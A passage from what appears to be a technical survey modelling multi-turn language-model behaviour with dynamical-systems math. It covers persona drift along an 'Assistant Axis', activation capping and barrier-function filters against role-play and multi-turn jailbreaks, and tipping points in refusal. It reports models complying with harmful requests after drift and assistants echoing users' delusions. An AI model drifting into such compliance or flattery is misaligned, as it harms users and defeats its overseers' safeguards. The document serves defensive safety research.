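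*Fundamental Limitations* is easy to confuse with *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), which studies how well any alignment algorithm can do with a given base model and reward. The 2026 paper therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that a prompt can undo alignment.

### The martingale test

A good fit shows only that the curve has the right shape. Researchers can also check a consequence of exact Bayesian updating without knowing the prior. The current probability must equal the average of the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each update is. Otherwise the direction of the next update would be predictable, and the current probability should already reflect it. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

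Suppose an observer with no initial view about a coin sees three heads in four tosses. A standard Bayesian rule, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), gives the next toss a 4/6 chance of heads. Another head would raise the estimate to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 28/42, the same as the current estimate of 4/6.

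The same must hold when a language model generates the next tosses itself, because its own guesses contain no new information about the coin. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave several models 50 simulated tosses and let them continue the sequence. Most models passed the test over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent over 100. On numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even over a short continuation.

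The long continuations are weaker evidence than the short ones, because a model with a 1% chance of going off course at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, even if it is otherwise perfectly Bayesian. Falck and colleagues make this point and rely mainly on the short continuations. The models they tested are now old, and sequences of random numbers are very different from ordinary conversation.

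Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a test closer to normal use. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the context. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently drawn answers removed most of the drift.

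The settled probabilities were not necessarily more accurate. On a common-sense test, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the long-run frequencies of its repeated answers. With the five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%. They also stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating. A model that ignored all evidence and always gave the same probabilities would still satisfy the property.

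*Martingale Score* (2025) tests the property by regressing each change in belief on the belief before it. Bayesian updating implies a slope of zero. If a model that is 70% confident in a claim moves to 75% on average, and one that is 30% confident moves to 25%, the slope is 0.25, a pattern the paper calls belief entrenchment. Random error in the measured beliefs pushes the slope below zero, as it did in the regressions of Dongre and colleagues. A positive slope is therefore good evidence of entrenchment, but a negative one could be noise.

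Some evidence also supports the Bayesian account. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families before any chat training, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. A trend towards Bayesian updating is compatible with the failures in the martingale tests. Together, these results support using Bayes' rule as an approximate description of average behaviour, and count against treating it as the exact rule a model follows.

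### Order effects

The order of the examples makes no difference to an exact Bayesian who treats them as independent, and the likelihood that Bigelow and colleagues use shares this property. If k of N examples contradict the persona, the evidence is γ N^(−α) (N − 2k), wherever those k examples appear. In the worked example with b = −6, six contradictory examples among 36 lower the probability from 95% to 50%. This prediction is untested because the persona tests did not mix supporting and contradictory examples.

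Falck and colleagues point out that a model which fails the martingale test must be sensitive to order. One simple form of sensitivity is that recent examples count for more. The toy equation describes this if its state is the accumulated evidence E and its input is the evidence e from the latest example:

Eₜ₊₁ = λ Eₜ + eₜ, with log odds b + Eₜ

Suppose b = −6, λ = 0.9, and each example adds 0.75 if it fits the persona and subtracts 0.75 if it contradicts it. If 18 contradictory examples come before 18 consistent ones, the persona's final probability is 36%. In the opposite order, it is about 1 in 90,000. The counting formula gives 0.2% for both orders.

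Fading would also change the conclusion about stability. Under one-sided input, E can't exceed 0.75/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5. That is still enough to raise the probability above 50% from a prior of −6, but from a prior of −9 the probability never rises above 18%. For b = −6, the fading model gives 3% after 4 examples and 53% after 16, close to the power law's 5% and 50%, but it eventually levels off at 82%.

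The measured probabilities in the persona tests levelled off near 100%, which rules out these particular numbers but not fading in general. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over random sequences of examples, which hides any effect of order. Giving a model the same examples in different orders would reveal any such effect.

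## Movement of the model's internal state

In the Bayesian models, the accumulated evidence is a hidden quantity that researchers infer from replies. Researchers can also measure a state directly by choosing a direction in a model's activation space and recording how far each reply lies along it. The most detailed example is the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues. In their data, a reply's position on this axis depends mostly on the latest user message, which suggests that deviations from the default fade quickly, although a model with considerable memory could produce the same statistics. Keeping the position within bounds reduces harmful replies but does not eliminate them.

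### Construction of the axis

Lu and colleagues calculated the axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the characters' average. For the characters, they wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They kept only the replies in which another model judged that the role was really being played, and took the activations from a middle layer of the network. For the default average, they used replies to the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none.

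Suppose activations have two coordinates, the default average is (5, 4) and the average over roles is (2, 0). The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The default average projects to 6.2 on this direction, and the average over roles projects to 1.2. The state x is the projection of each new reply on the same direction.

One can compute such a difference for any two sets of replies, so the direction needs independent support. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the roles differ most was close to the axis in all three models they studied. They also found that steering activations away from the default made the models claim more often to be a person or some other entity, while steering towards it led to fewer harmful replies to role-play attacks.

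The axis may not be the only direction with these properties. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar one and uses it "only as a measurement scale". Its results suggest that the internal difference between the assistant and a role-played character is partly the difference between the assistant and a story. A projection could therefore be low just because the user has asked for fiction.

### Drift in four kinds of conversation

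The drift experiment used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, played the user. Each of the four domains had 100 conversations, based on five invented users with 20 topics each. One user was a physics student who needed help with a simulation, and another was a graduate student who wanted to talk about perfectionism late at night.

All three models stayed near their default during coding but drifted from it during therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted somewhat during writing help, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Llama drifted most in the philosophical discussions.

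Each point on a drift curve is an average over the conversations that reached that turn, with a minimum of ten conversations. If the conversations closest to the default ended early, the average would fall even if no single conversation moved. A falling curve is also compatible with two very different values of λ, because the model might be accumulating the effect of many similar messages, or it might be responding only to the latest message while the messages become more intense.

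### The latest message and the previous position

To separate these possibilities, one can use the toy equation with the projection as its state:

xₜ₊₁ = λ xₜ + k uₜ + wₜ

Here xₜ is the position of the previous reply, uₜ is the user's latest message, and xₜ₊₁ is the position of the reply to it. Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them in two linear regressions. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply.

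At λ = 1, each message would determine the change in position, so the position would depend on the sum of all the messages so far. At λ = 0, the latest message alone would determine the position. The regressions look much more like the second case. If so, one ordinary coding question should bring a drifted model most of the way back.

The low figure for the change needs a closer look, though. Suppose first that successive messages are independent, and let V be the variance of x. The covariance between successive positions is then λV, so the change has variance 2V − 2λV = 2(1 − λ)V. The message adds the same amount of variance to the position and to the change, so

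R² for the change = R² for the position / (2(1 − λ))

At λ = 0, the R² for the change would be half the R² for the position, or 0.27 to 0.38, and it would be larger at higher λ. The measured value of 0.10 is too low for any λ between 0 and 1. So under this model, successive messages must resemble each other, as we would expect when a whole conversation is about code or someone's feelings.

If messages are correlated, the two R² values no longer determine λ. The table shows two versions of the equation. In both, the correlation between messages decays geometrically with the number of turns between them, and the noise is set to give an R² of 0.65 for the position.

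| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between successive messages | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| R² for the position | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| R² for the change | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A deviation disappears by the next turn in the first version, but 60% of it remains in the second. In the second version, the latest message predicts the position well partly because it resembles the earlier messages, which still affect the position.

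Lu and colleagues note that each message depends on the conversation so far. The simulated users read the model's replies before writing, so a strange reply could prompt a strange message, which would carry information about the previous position. A regression on both the previous position and the message would estimate λ, but they only ran a separate regression on each. Sending the same message after different histories would be an even better test. For example, if the last replies in two transcripts are at 2 and 6, and the same coding question leads to replies at 5 and 6, the gap has shrunk from 4 to 1 and λ is about 0.25.

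In one of their case studies, a user told Qwen to play a dealer in inside information, and its projection fell. Later requests for ordinary explanations gradually brought the projection back to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the samples, whereas it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. Its refusals had recovered less fully than its projection, so something in the transcript still affected its replies in a way that the axis did not capture.

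### Evidence from newer models

None of the three models in the study was a frontier model, and none reasoned before replying (Qwen can, but the researchers switched this off). *ContextEcho* comes closest to replicating the study on newer models, but it measures only behaviour. It copies a long coding session at several points, asks the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as which programming language it likes best, and then discards the copy. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it keeps to the usual assistant manner. *ContextEcho* compares these scores with the same model's scores after meaningless filler of equal length.

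For 17 of 23 models from ten organisations, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted the size of the gap well. The gap was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Unrelated or shuffled coding sessions had a similar effect.

For constant input and a low λ, the toy equation predicts a gap that appears early and then stays level. But the main session had 1,242 user turns and only 12 measuring points. If the first measurement came after a hundred turns, even a model with λ = 0.95 would already be very close to its steady level. The data therefore support a steady level but don't show how quickly the models approach it.

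### Position and later harmful replies

Movement along the axis matters for safety only if it accompanies worse behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 openings. In the second turn, they followed each opening with one of 440 harmful questions, repeating the opening for each question, and counted the harmful replies.

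The further the first reply lay from the default, the higher the rate of harmful replies tended to be, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the default therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in these rates. Each rate is an average over 440 questions, so distance would predict a single reply less well. The angel and demon personas lay about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Replies near the default very rarely led to harmful ones, so closeness to the default is better evidence of safety than distance from it is of danger.

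This correlation doesn't show that position causes harmful replies, because the instruction to play a demon could cause both. The steering experiments and a method that intervenes only when the projection is low provide better evidence of causation.

### Activation capping

Activation capping sets a minimum for the projection, so despite its name it is a floor. At each chosen layer it replaces the activation h with

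h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the floor. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the new activation is (3.8, 3.4). Its projection onto v is 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5. Its coordinate in the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is 1 before and after capping. Capping therefore keeps one coordinate inside a set and does not constrain the others.

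Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They put the floor close to the default assistant's average projection, so capping probably alters many ordinary replies as well as extreme ones. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 role-play attacks. Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and it rose slightly on some. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the one that did best on these same tests.

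They also replayed several conversations with capping. In one, the original Llama had encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with others. The replays used the original user messages, so they do not show how a real user would have responded to the changed replies.

A small capping experiment also gives a clue to where the memory is. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Qwen 3 32B processed one of the drifting conversations twice, once normally and once with capping only while it wrote its replies. The replies differed in position between the two runs, but the activations on the user's messages were largely the same. So the position does not persist between replies, and the paper suggests that attention to stored activations from earlier replies may restore it each time. If so, λ summarises how strongly a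 new reply draws on earlier ones, and it could vary from message to message.

### What a bounded coordinate guarantees

Without capping, the attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% cut would leave success rates of 26% to 35%, even though the projection never fell below the floor at the capped layers. Bounding this coordinate therefore makes harmful behaviour less likely but does not rule it out.

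Control theory has an exact condition for when bounding a summary of a system's state is enough to keep the system safe. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) counts a value of the summary as safe only if no unsafe state of the full system maps to it. On the Assistant Axis, a projection of 5 would be safe only if no activation with that projection leads to a harmful reply. Some attacks succeed despite capping, so not every projection above the floor meets this condition.

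The boundary between safe and unsafe activations may also be curved, but a floor on a projection always gives a flat one. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains small neural networks to recognise unsafe activations and moves the model's activations away from the unsafe region. Replacing these networks with linear boundaries raised the rate of harmful replies from 0.86% to 2.89%.

The meaning of a fixed direction can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They measured the separation by subtracting the false answer's score from the true answer's score and adding up these margins over many questions. If the true answer to one question scores 3 and the false one −2, that question contributes 5. If the scores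 later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the false answer is now classified as true along that direction.

The researchers replayed a conversation in which an AI talks about its own consciousness, and another in which it makes claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed about the same. The model's answers also changed, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. In some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points in the conversation.

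Lampinen and colleagues did not test the Assistant Axis, and the capped replays suggest that the axis keeps enough of its meaning to be useful over a conversation. But the results from Lampinen and colleagues show that a floor calibrated on short exchanges needs to be tested again in long ones.

### Barrier functions

A floor prevents the state from being outside a set but ignores how quickly it approaches the edge. A barrier function B(x) measures the remaining margin. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) uses a condition that, with a constant c between 0 and 1, amounts to

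B(xₜ₊₁) ≥ c B(xₜ)

If c = 0.6 and the margin is 5, the next margin must be at least 3 and the one after that at least 1.8. The margin can shrink towards zero but never become negative, so the safe set is forward invariant.

In the earlier toy model of refusals, x was the drop in refusal probability, with λ = 0.6 and k = 0.1, and the safe set was x < 0.4. Take B(x) = 0.4 − x and c = 0.6, and leave out the noise. The condition becomes

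0.4 − 0.6x − 0.1u ≥ 0.6(0.4 − x)

The terms in x cancel, which leaves u ≤ 1.6. So a user who presses at a strength of at most 1.6 can't push x past 0.4 from inside the set, however long the conversation. The proof takes one line because the equation is known and the input has a limit. For a real conversation, researchers have to learn the equation from data and decide which messages to allow for.

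### A learned state equation for dialogue

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, do this without access to the chat model's activations. A separate model turns each user message into an embedding uₜ and each reply into an embedding zₜ. Two neural networks, f and g, then form a state equation:

- xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ), starting from x₀ = 0
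- zₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ)

The state x is a list of 768 numbers with no assigned meaning. Training adjusts f and g until the predicted reply embeddings are close to the real ones, so x comes to hold whatever information about the history helps the prediction. Here f replaces λ and k, and can make the effect of a message depend on what came before it.

A third network, h(xₜ₋₁, uₜ), predicts how a judge would rate the next reply. It outputs the probability of an unsafe rating minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, h is −0.4. The barrier function is the largest value of h over all the messages the user might send, plus a safety margin η. The sign convention is the reverse of the one above, so a negative value means that none of these messages should lead to an unsafe reply.

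Their theorem states that the conversation stays safe if two conditions hold at every turn:

- the barrier function is negative at the current state
- it would also be negative at the next state, whichever available message the user sends

The second condition rules out harmless replies that leave the model one message away from an unsafe reply. Both conditions must hold at every turn, so checking them only at the start doesn't guarantee safety for the whole conversation. The theorem is about the learned equation, so it applies to the chat model only if f and h are accurate for every message in the allowed set.

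Nobody can compute the maximum over all reasonable messages, so Hu and colleagues assume in training that the attacks in their data are the worst possible messages at each turn. In use, the system blocks a message if h + η is zero or more. This checks only the message actually sent, which is easier than checking the theorem's condition on all messages that could be sent.

With a margin of η = 0.001, the success rates of three kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-4o fell from 56–73% to 3–33%. All three kinds also succeeded less often against OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The rates would have been zero if the theorem's assumptions had held. This margin also lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 66% to 47%, because the filter blocked many harmless questions. With η = 0, the score fell by less than two points, but more attacks got through.

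## Attractors and tipping points

In the toy equation, each pressure has only one steady level, and a conversation with λ below 1 approaches it from any starting point. A system with strong feedback can have two or more stable states under the same pressure, and its history determines which one it reaches. There is fairly good experimental evidence that conversations between language models move towards characteristic regions, but much weaker evidence that a chat model jumps between two stable states.

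### End regions in debates between models

In June 2026, Ko and Geiping published a study in which language models debated 20 topics, such as school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. In the main experiments, seven models debated either copies of themselves (self-play) or each other. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result reflected the model's manner more than the subject. A model's end region is the cloud of points representing its final self-play replies on all the topics.

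The self-play debates started close together and separated by model as they went on. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of them with new random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions. The models also separated when neither copy had a side to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, and Grok 4.1 for disagreeing.

The regions are broad, however. A silhouette score compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and ranges from −1 to 1. On a two-dimensional map of the final replies, the score was 0.07 for groups based on the model and −0.03 for groups based on the topic. The grouping by model is weak but real, since randomly shuffled labels almost never scored that high.

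Ko and Geiping also use a separation score. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the average squared distance of the model's end points from their own centre. They interpret values above 1 as separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. (The eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, took part only in ten-turn self-play.) But this score can't fall below 1. Suppose two models both have end points at −1 and 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The average squared distance from the centre is 1, so the score is 2 even though the two regions are identical.

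If a region attracted conversations on every topic, replies on different topics should also become more alike. Their spread shrank for only three of the eight models, with the largest drop, 40%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It grew for the other five, and for Claude Haiku it grew by about half.

For the mixed pairs, the researchers measured how far each model moved towards its partner's self-play end point. Suppose model A ends at 0 in self-play and model B at 10, and they end at 3 and 6 when they debate each other. A has moved 0.3 of the way and B 0.4, so A influences B slightly more than B influences A, and the gap between them has shrunk by 70%.

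In the experiments, the gap between paired models shrank by 24% on average. It shrank by 68% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and not at all between Grok and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved the least, 0.27 of the way, and clearly pulled four of its five partners more than they pulled it. Its partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 0.67 of the way, but it had only one partner.

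Random variation probably inflates these movements. In 384 dimensions, each end point deviates from its region's centre in a different direction. Moving from that end point to either a fresh run of the same model or the partner's end point therefore means moving partly back towards the centre. As a result, a model that ignored its partner would still seem to move towards it. The shrinking gap doesn't have this bias, so it is better evidence of influence.

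Ko and Geiping also recount a case that Anthropic described in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies went from discussing philosophy to thanking each other, and then to exchanging symbols with hardly any words.

### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied the paraphrasing loop mentioned earlier over 15 rounds. At each round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one. They compared each version Tᵢ with the version from two rounds earlier:

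τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here d is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. For comparison, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, equivalent to a τ of 0.32.

A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so τ alone can't show a cycle. Comparing all the rounds does show one, because versions from even rounds resembled each other, as did versions from odd rounds, but the two groups differed. In one example, the US Senate filibuster was called a "safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 and a "protection" in round 8.

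The cycle persisted under a random choice among four prompts at each round, a rotation of four models and higher temperatures. When the researchers also altered 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The texts kept returning close to the cycle despite repeated disturbance, which is stronger evidence of an attractor than a common ending would be.

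When the model also saw the previous version and had to write something different from both, the cycle lengthened from two rounds to three. A chat model sees its whole transcript, so a two-round cycle in paraphrasing doesn't imply one in conversation. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, by Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, reports that in repeated rephrasing and translation, models sometimes settled into a small recurring set of sentences and sometimes kept producing new ones.

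### Return after a disturbance

To count as an attractor, a region must draw in conversations from many starting points, keep them there as more turns pass, and draw them back after a small disturbance. Ko and Geiping's debates mainly test the first condition, since all stopped by turn 20 and none included a disturbance.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested directly whether a model returns to its earlier course after a disturbance, mostly using GPT-4o mini. Kaplanski fed the model's output back in as input for 30 steps and inserted extra text at one step, then sorted the end states into clusters and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run from the same prompt. After an insertion of 400 tokens, the two runs ended in different clusters about 67% of the time. Two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time,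 so ordinary randomness accounts for roughly half of the 67%.

Lasting escape from the original cluster depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens caused lasting escape in 36% of runs. When it kept the full history, 400 tokens caused lasting escape in about 50% of runs, and 1,500 tokens did so in 75% to 80%. Some of the apparent return to an attractor therefore happened because the loop had dropped the inserted text. In a chat with a full transcript, an inserted message stays in the state and continues to affect later replies.

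When a model repeats the same tokens in a loop, the difficulty of leaving the loop can be calculated. If the loop's next token scores Δ higher than the only plausible alternative, the chance r of leaving at that step is about exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature, so ln r ≈ −Δ/T. With Δ = 5, r is 0.7% at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 0.5. Farid fits a straight line to ln r against 1/T and compares its slope with the smallest Δ in the loop, where escape is easiest.

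This lead grew during the loops in Farid's experiments, and *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that reasoning models also become more confident as they repeat a passage. When one in a thousand training examples looped, the model became less likely to escape a loop the longer it lasted. Mathematical models of tipping points require this kind of feedback, in which a behaviour makes itself more likely.

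### How feedback creates two stable states

Let q be the firmness of a reply, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a firm refusal. Suppose that each reply takes its cue from the previous one:

qₜ₊₁ = σ(8(qₜ − 0.5)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A value that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there. One that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.40, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07, and settles near 0.02. One that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.60, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93, and settles near 0.98. The map therefore has three fixed points, near 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98.

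The slope of the map at a fixed point is the factor by which each turn multiplies a small deviation, so it acts as a local λ. Here the slope is 8q(1 − q). It is 0.17 at the two outer points, where deviations fade quickly, and 2 at the middle point, where they double each turn. The middle point is the boundary between the two stable states.

Two stable states require a feedback strength above 4. If the feedback strength is g instead of 8, the curve's slope at any q is g σ(1 − σ), which is at most g/4 because σ(1 − σ) never exceeds 1/4. A fixed point is where the curve crosses the diagonal line on which the next q equals the current one. The curve starts above this line at q = 0 and ends below it at q = 1. To cross it three times, as two stable states require, the curve must at some point rise more steeply than the diagonal, which has a slope of 1. This is impossible if g is 4 or less. At g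 = 3, for example, q settles at 0.5 whether it starts at 0.45 or 0.55.

Random sampling can carry a conversation across the boundary between the two stable states. The states are therefore long-lasting rather than permanent, and a long enough conversation will reach both.

### Tipping in human arguments

Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, uses a more general version of this map to describe how arguments between people break down:

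qₜ₊₁ = σ(β(α qₜ − κ))

Here q is the probability that a speaker tries to repair a misunderstanding. The benefit of mutual repair is α, and β sets how sharply speakers respond to costs and benefits. The load κ grows as the speakers attach different emotions to the same words. The feedback strength is αβ, and the map above uses α = 2, β = 4 and κ = 1.

With this α and β, the high state disappears once κ rises above 1.266, and the low state disappears once κ falls below 0.734. Both states exist between these thresholds. If the two speakers have different feedback strengths, instability is possible only if the product of the strengths exceeds 16. Strengths of 3 and 6 could therefore be enough, even though 3 is too weak for two identical speakers.

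All the data come from people, including 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. Litchiowong looked for growing variance as a warning sign and didn't estimate α or β. The variance should grow as κ approaches the upper threshold, because the slope at the high state rises to 1 and disturbances fade more slowly.

In the Wikipedia data, the variance of the emotional mismatch fell over the five turns before an attack, and fell faster than in civil discussions. Litchiowong suggests that the variance had peaked earlier and dropped as the discussion settled into its new state. This is possible, but the predicted rise does not appear in those turns. A second data set, from Reddit, gave mixed results.

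### Competition for attention

Other equations start from the attention mechanism inside language models. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) calculate how many acceptable outputs a model produces before it switches to unacceptable ones. They reduce the network to a single attention head and represent the prompt by a vector A, acceptable output by B and unacceptable output by D.

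After an output B, the head forms a weighted average of all the vectors so far, in which a vector P has a weight proportional to exp(P·B/T). Here T is a scaling constant of the network, not the sampling temperature. The next output is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with this average. If the prompt is a single vector, the number of B outputs before the first D is

n* = (A·B − A·D) exp(A·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

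rounded up to a whole number. Suppose that A·B = 0.6, A·D = 0.25, B·B = 0.6 and B·D = 0.7. The prompt then favours B by 0.35, and each B output favours D by 0.1. The exponentials cancel, so n* is 3.5, which rounds up to 4. After three B outputs the balance still favours B by 0.05, and after four it favours D by 0.05.

Each further vector in the conversation adds a similar term to the numerator. A message C with C·B = 0.6 and C·D = 0.8 would subtract 0.2 from the numerator, which lowers n* to 1.5, or 2 after rounding. So the formula predicts that one unhelpful message can make the switch happen earlier.

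This kind of tipping builds up over successive outputs rather than being a jump between two stable states. It requires B·D to be larger than B·B, so every acceptable output brings the unacceptable one closer. That is possible only if D is longer than B, since B·D can't exceed the product of their lengths. Johnson and Huo report that differences in cosine, which ignores length, were typically 10 to 100 times smaller than differences in the dot products. The predictions may therefore depend heavily on the lengths of the vectors as well as on what they represent.

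Johnson and Huo measured the dot products in six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2. For B and for D, they averaged the embeddings of six phrases they had chosen themselves. The formula assumes a single attention head. It correctly predicted whether the switch came immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, but predicting "immediately" every time would have been right in 13. A guesser with that success rate would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time, so the test supports the formula only weakly. None of the models had chat training.

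Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the calculation to many layers. Each layer keeps a copy of its input and adds an attention average to it. Let p be the share of the prompt vector in the result, so that the state is pA + (1 − p)B. The output switches when this state has equal dot products with B and D, which happens at

p* = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

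With the numbers above, p* is 0.1/0.45 = 0.22. In the single-head example, the prompt's share after n outputs is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.25 after three outputs and 0.20 after four, so the switch again comes after the fourth output. Adding layers changes how quickly the share falls, but not the threshold.

The derivation assumes one attention head per layer, ignores word position and leaves out the transformations that each layer learns in training. Huo and Johnson tested seven models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and correctly predicted an immediate or a delayed switch in 19 of 21 cases without fitting any parameters. However, they predicted the switch from the sign of C·(D − B), where C is the embedding of the current text, so the test doesn't show whether the formula handles the number of layers correctly.

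### A user and an assistant that reinforce each other

Feedback can also run through the user. In the equations of Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, the state is the user's belief. H is the log odds that the user gives to a delusional view over an objective one, so H = 0 means undecided. For a user with no initial leaning, the rate of change is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H, where sinh H = (e^H − e^−H)/2

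The second term pulls the belief back towards 0, and *r* is the rate at which the user would change their mind in either direction without the assistant. The feedback *a* is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how strongly flattery moves the user, so either a sceptical user or an assistant that doesn't echo can keep *a* low.

Near zero, sinh H is close to H, so the right side is about (a − 2r)H. If a is below 2r, small leanings fade and the undecided state is stable. If a is above 2r, they grow until the second term, which rises exponentially, balances the first, so there are two stable states instead of one. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. At a = 1.5, the belief settles at H = 1.62 or −1.62, so the user ends up 84% confident in either the delusional or the objective view.

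Outside evidence adds a constant pull towards the objective view. In this example, a pull of more than 0.33 eliminates the delusional state, so the user's belief crosses to the objective side and stays there after the evidence stops. A weaker pull reduces the user's conviction only while the evidence continues.

Ghosh and colleagues present no data and assume all the parameter values. In their equations, the assistant responds only to the user's current belief, not to a transcript of the conversation. To test the threshold, researchers would need to measure how much a real assistant's agreement rises with the user's confidence, and how much that agreement changes real users' beliefs.

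### Raising and lowering the pressure

A tipping point and a steep but reversible response can look the same while pressure is rising. For instance, the curve for accumulating examples is steep near its crossover but has only one value for each amount of evidence. Researchers can tell the two apart by raising the pressure in steps, lowering it again, and checking whether the behaviour returns along the same path.

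The table shows this test applied to the firmness of replies. One version of the map has α = 2 and β = 4, so its feedback strength is 8. The other, qₜ₊₁ = σ(3(qₜ − 0.5) − 4(κ − 1)), has a feedback strength of 3 and the same direct sensitivity to pressure. The values in the table are the levels at which q settles.

| Pressure κ | Feedback 8, rising | Feedback 8, falling | Feedback 3, both directions |
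|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 1.4 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

With a feedback strength of 3, firmness falls steeply as the pressure κ rises but recovers as soon as the pressure eases. With a strength of 8, firmness collapses when κ passes 1.266 and doesn't recover until κ falls below 0.734, 42% lower. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis.

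Behaviour must have time to settle at each step, because slow recovery alone also makes the paths under rising and falling pressure differ. In the linear toy equation with λ = 0.6 and k = 0.1, if the pressure is 1, then 2, then 1 again, for one turn each, the deviation is 0.10 at the first pressure of 1 and 0.256 at the second, although the steady level is 0.25 both times. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports such a gap between an agent's emotional decline and its recovery. The gap was zero without an added state variable and grew with that variable's inertia. Inertia alone can explain the gap, so it is not evidence of two stable states.

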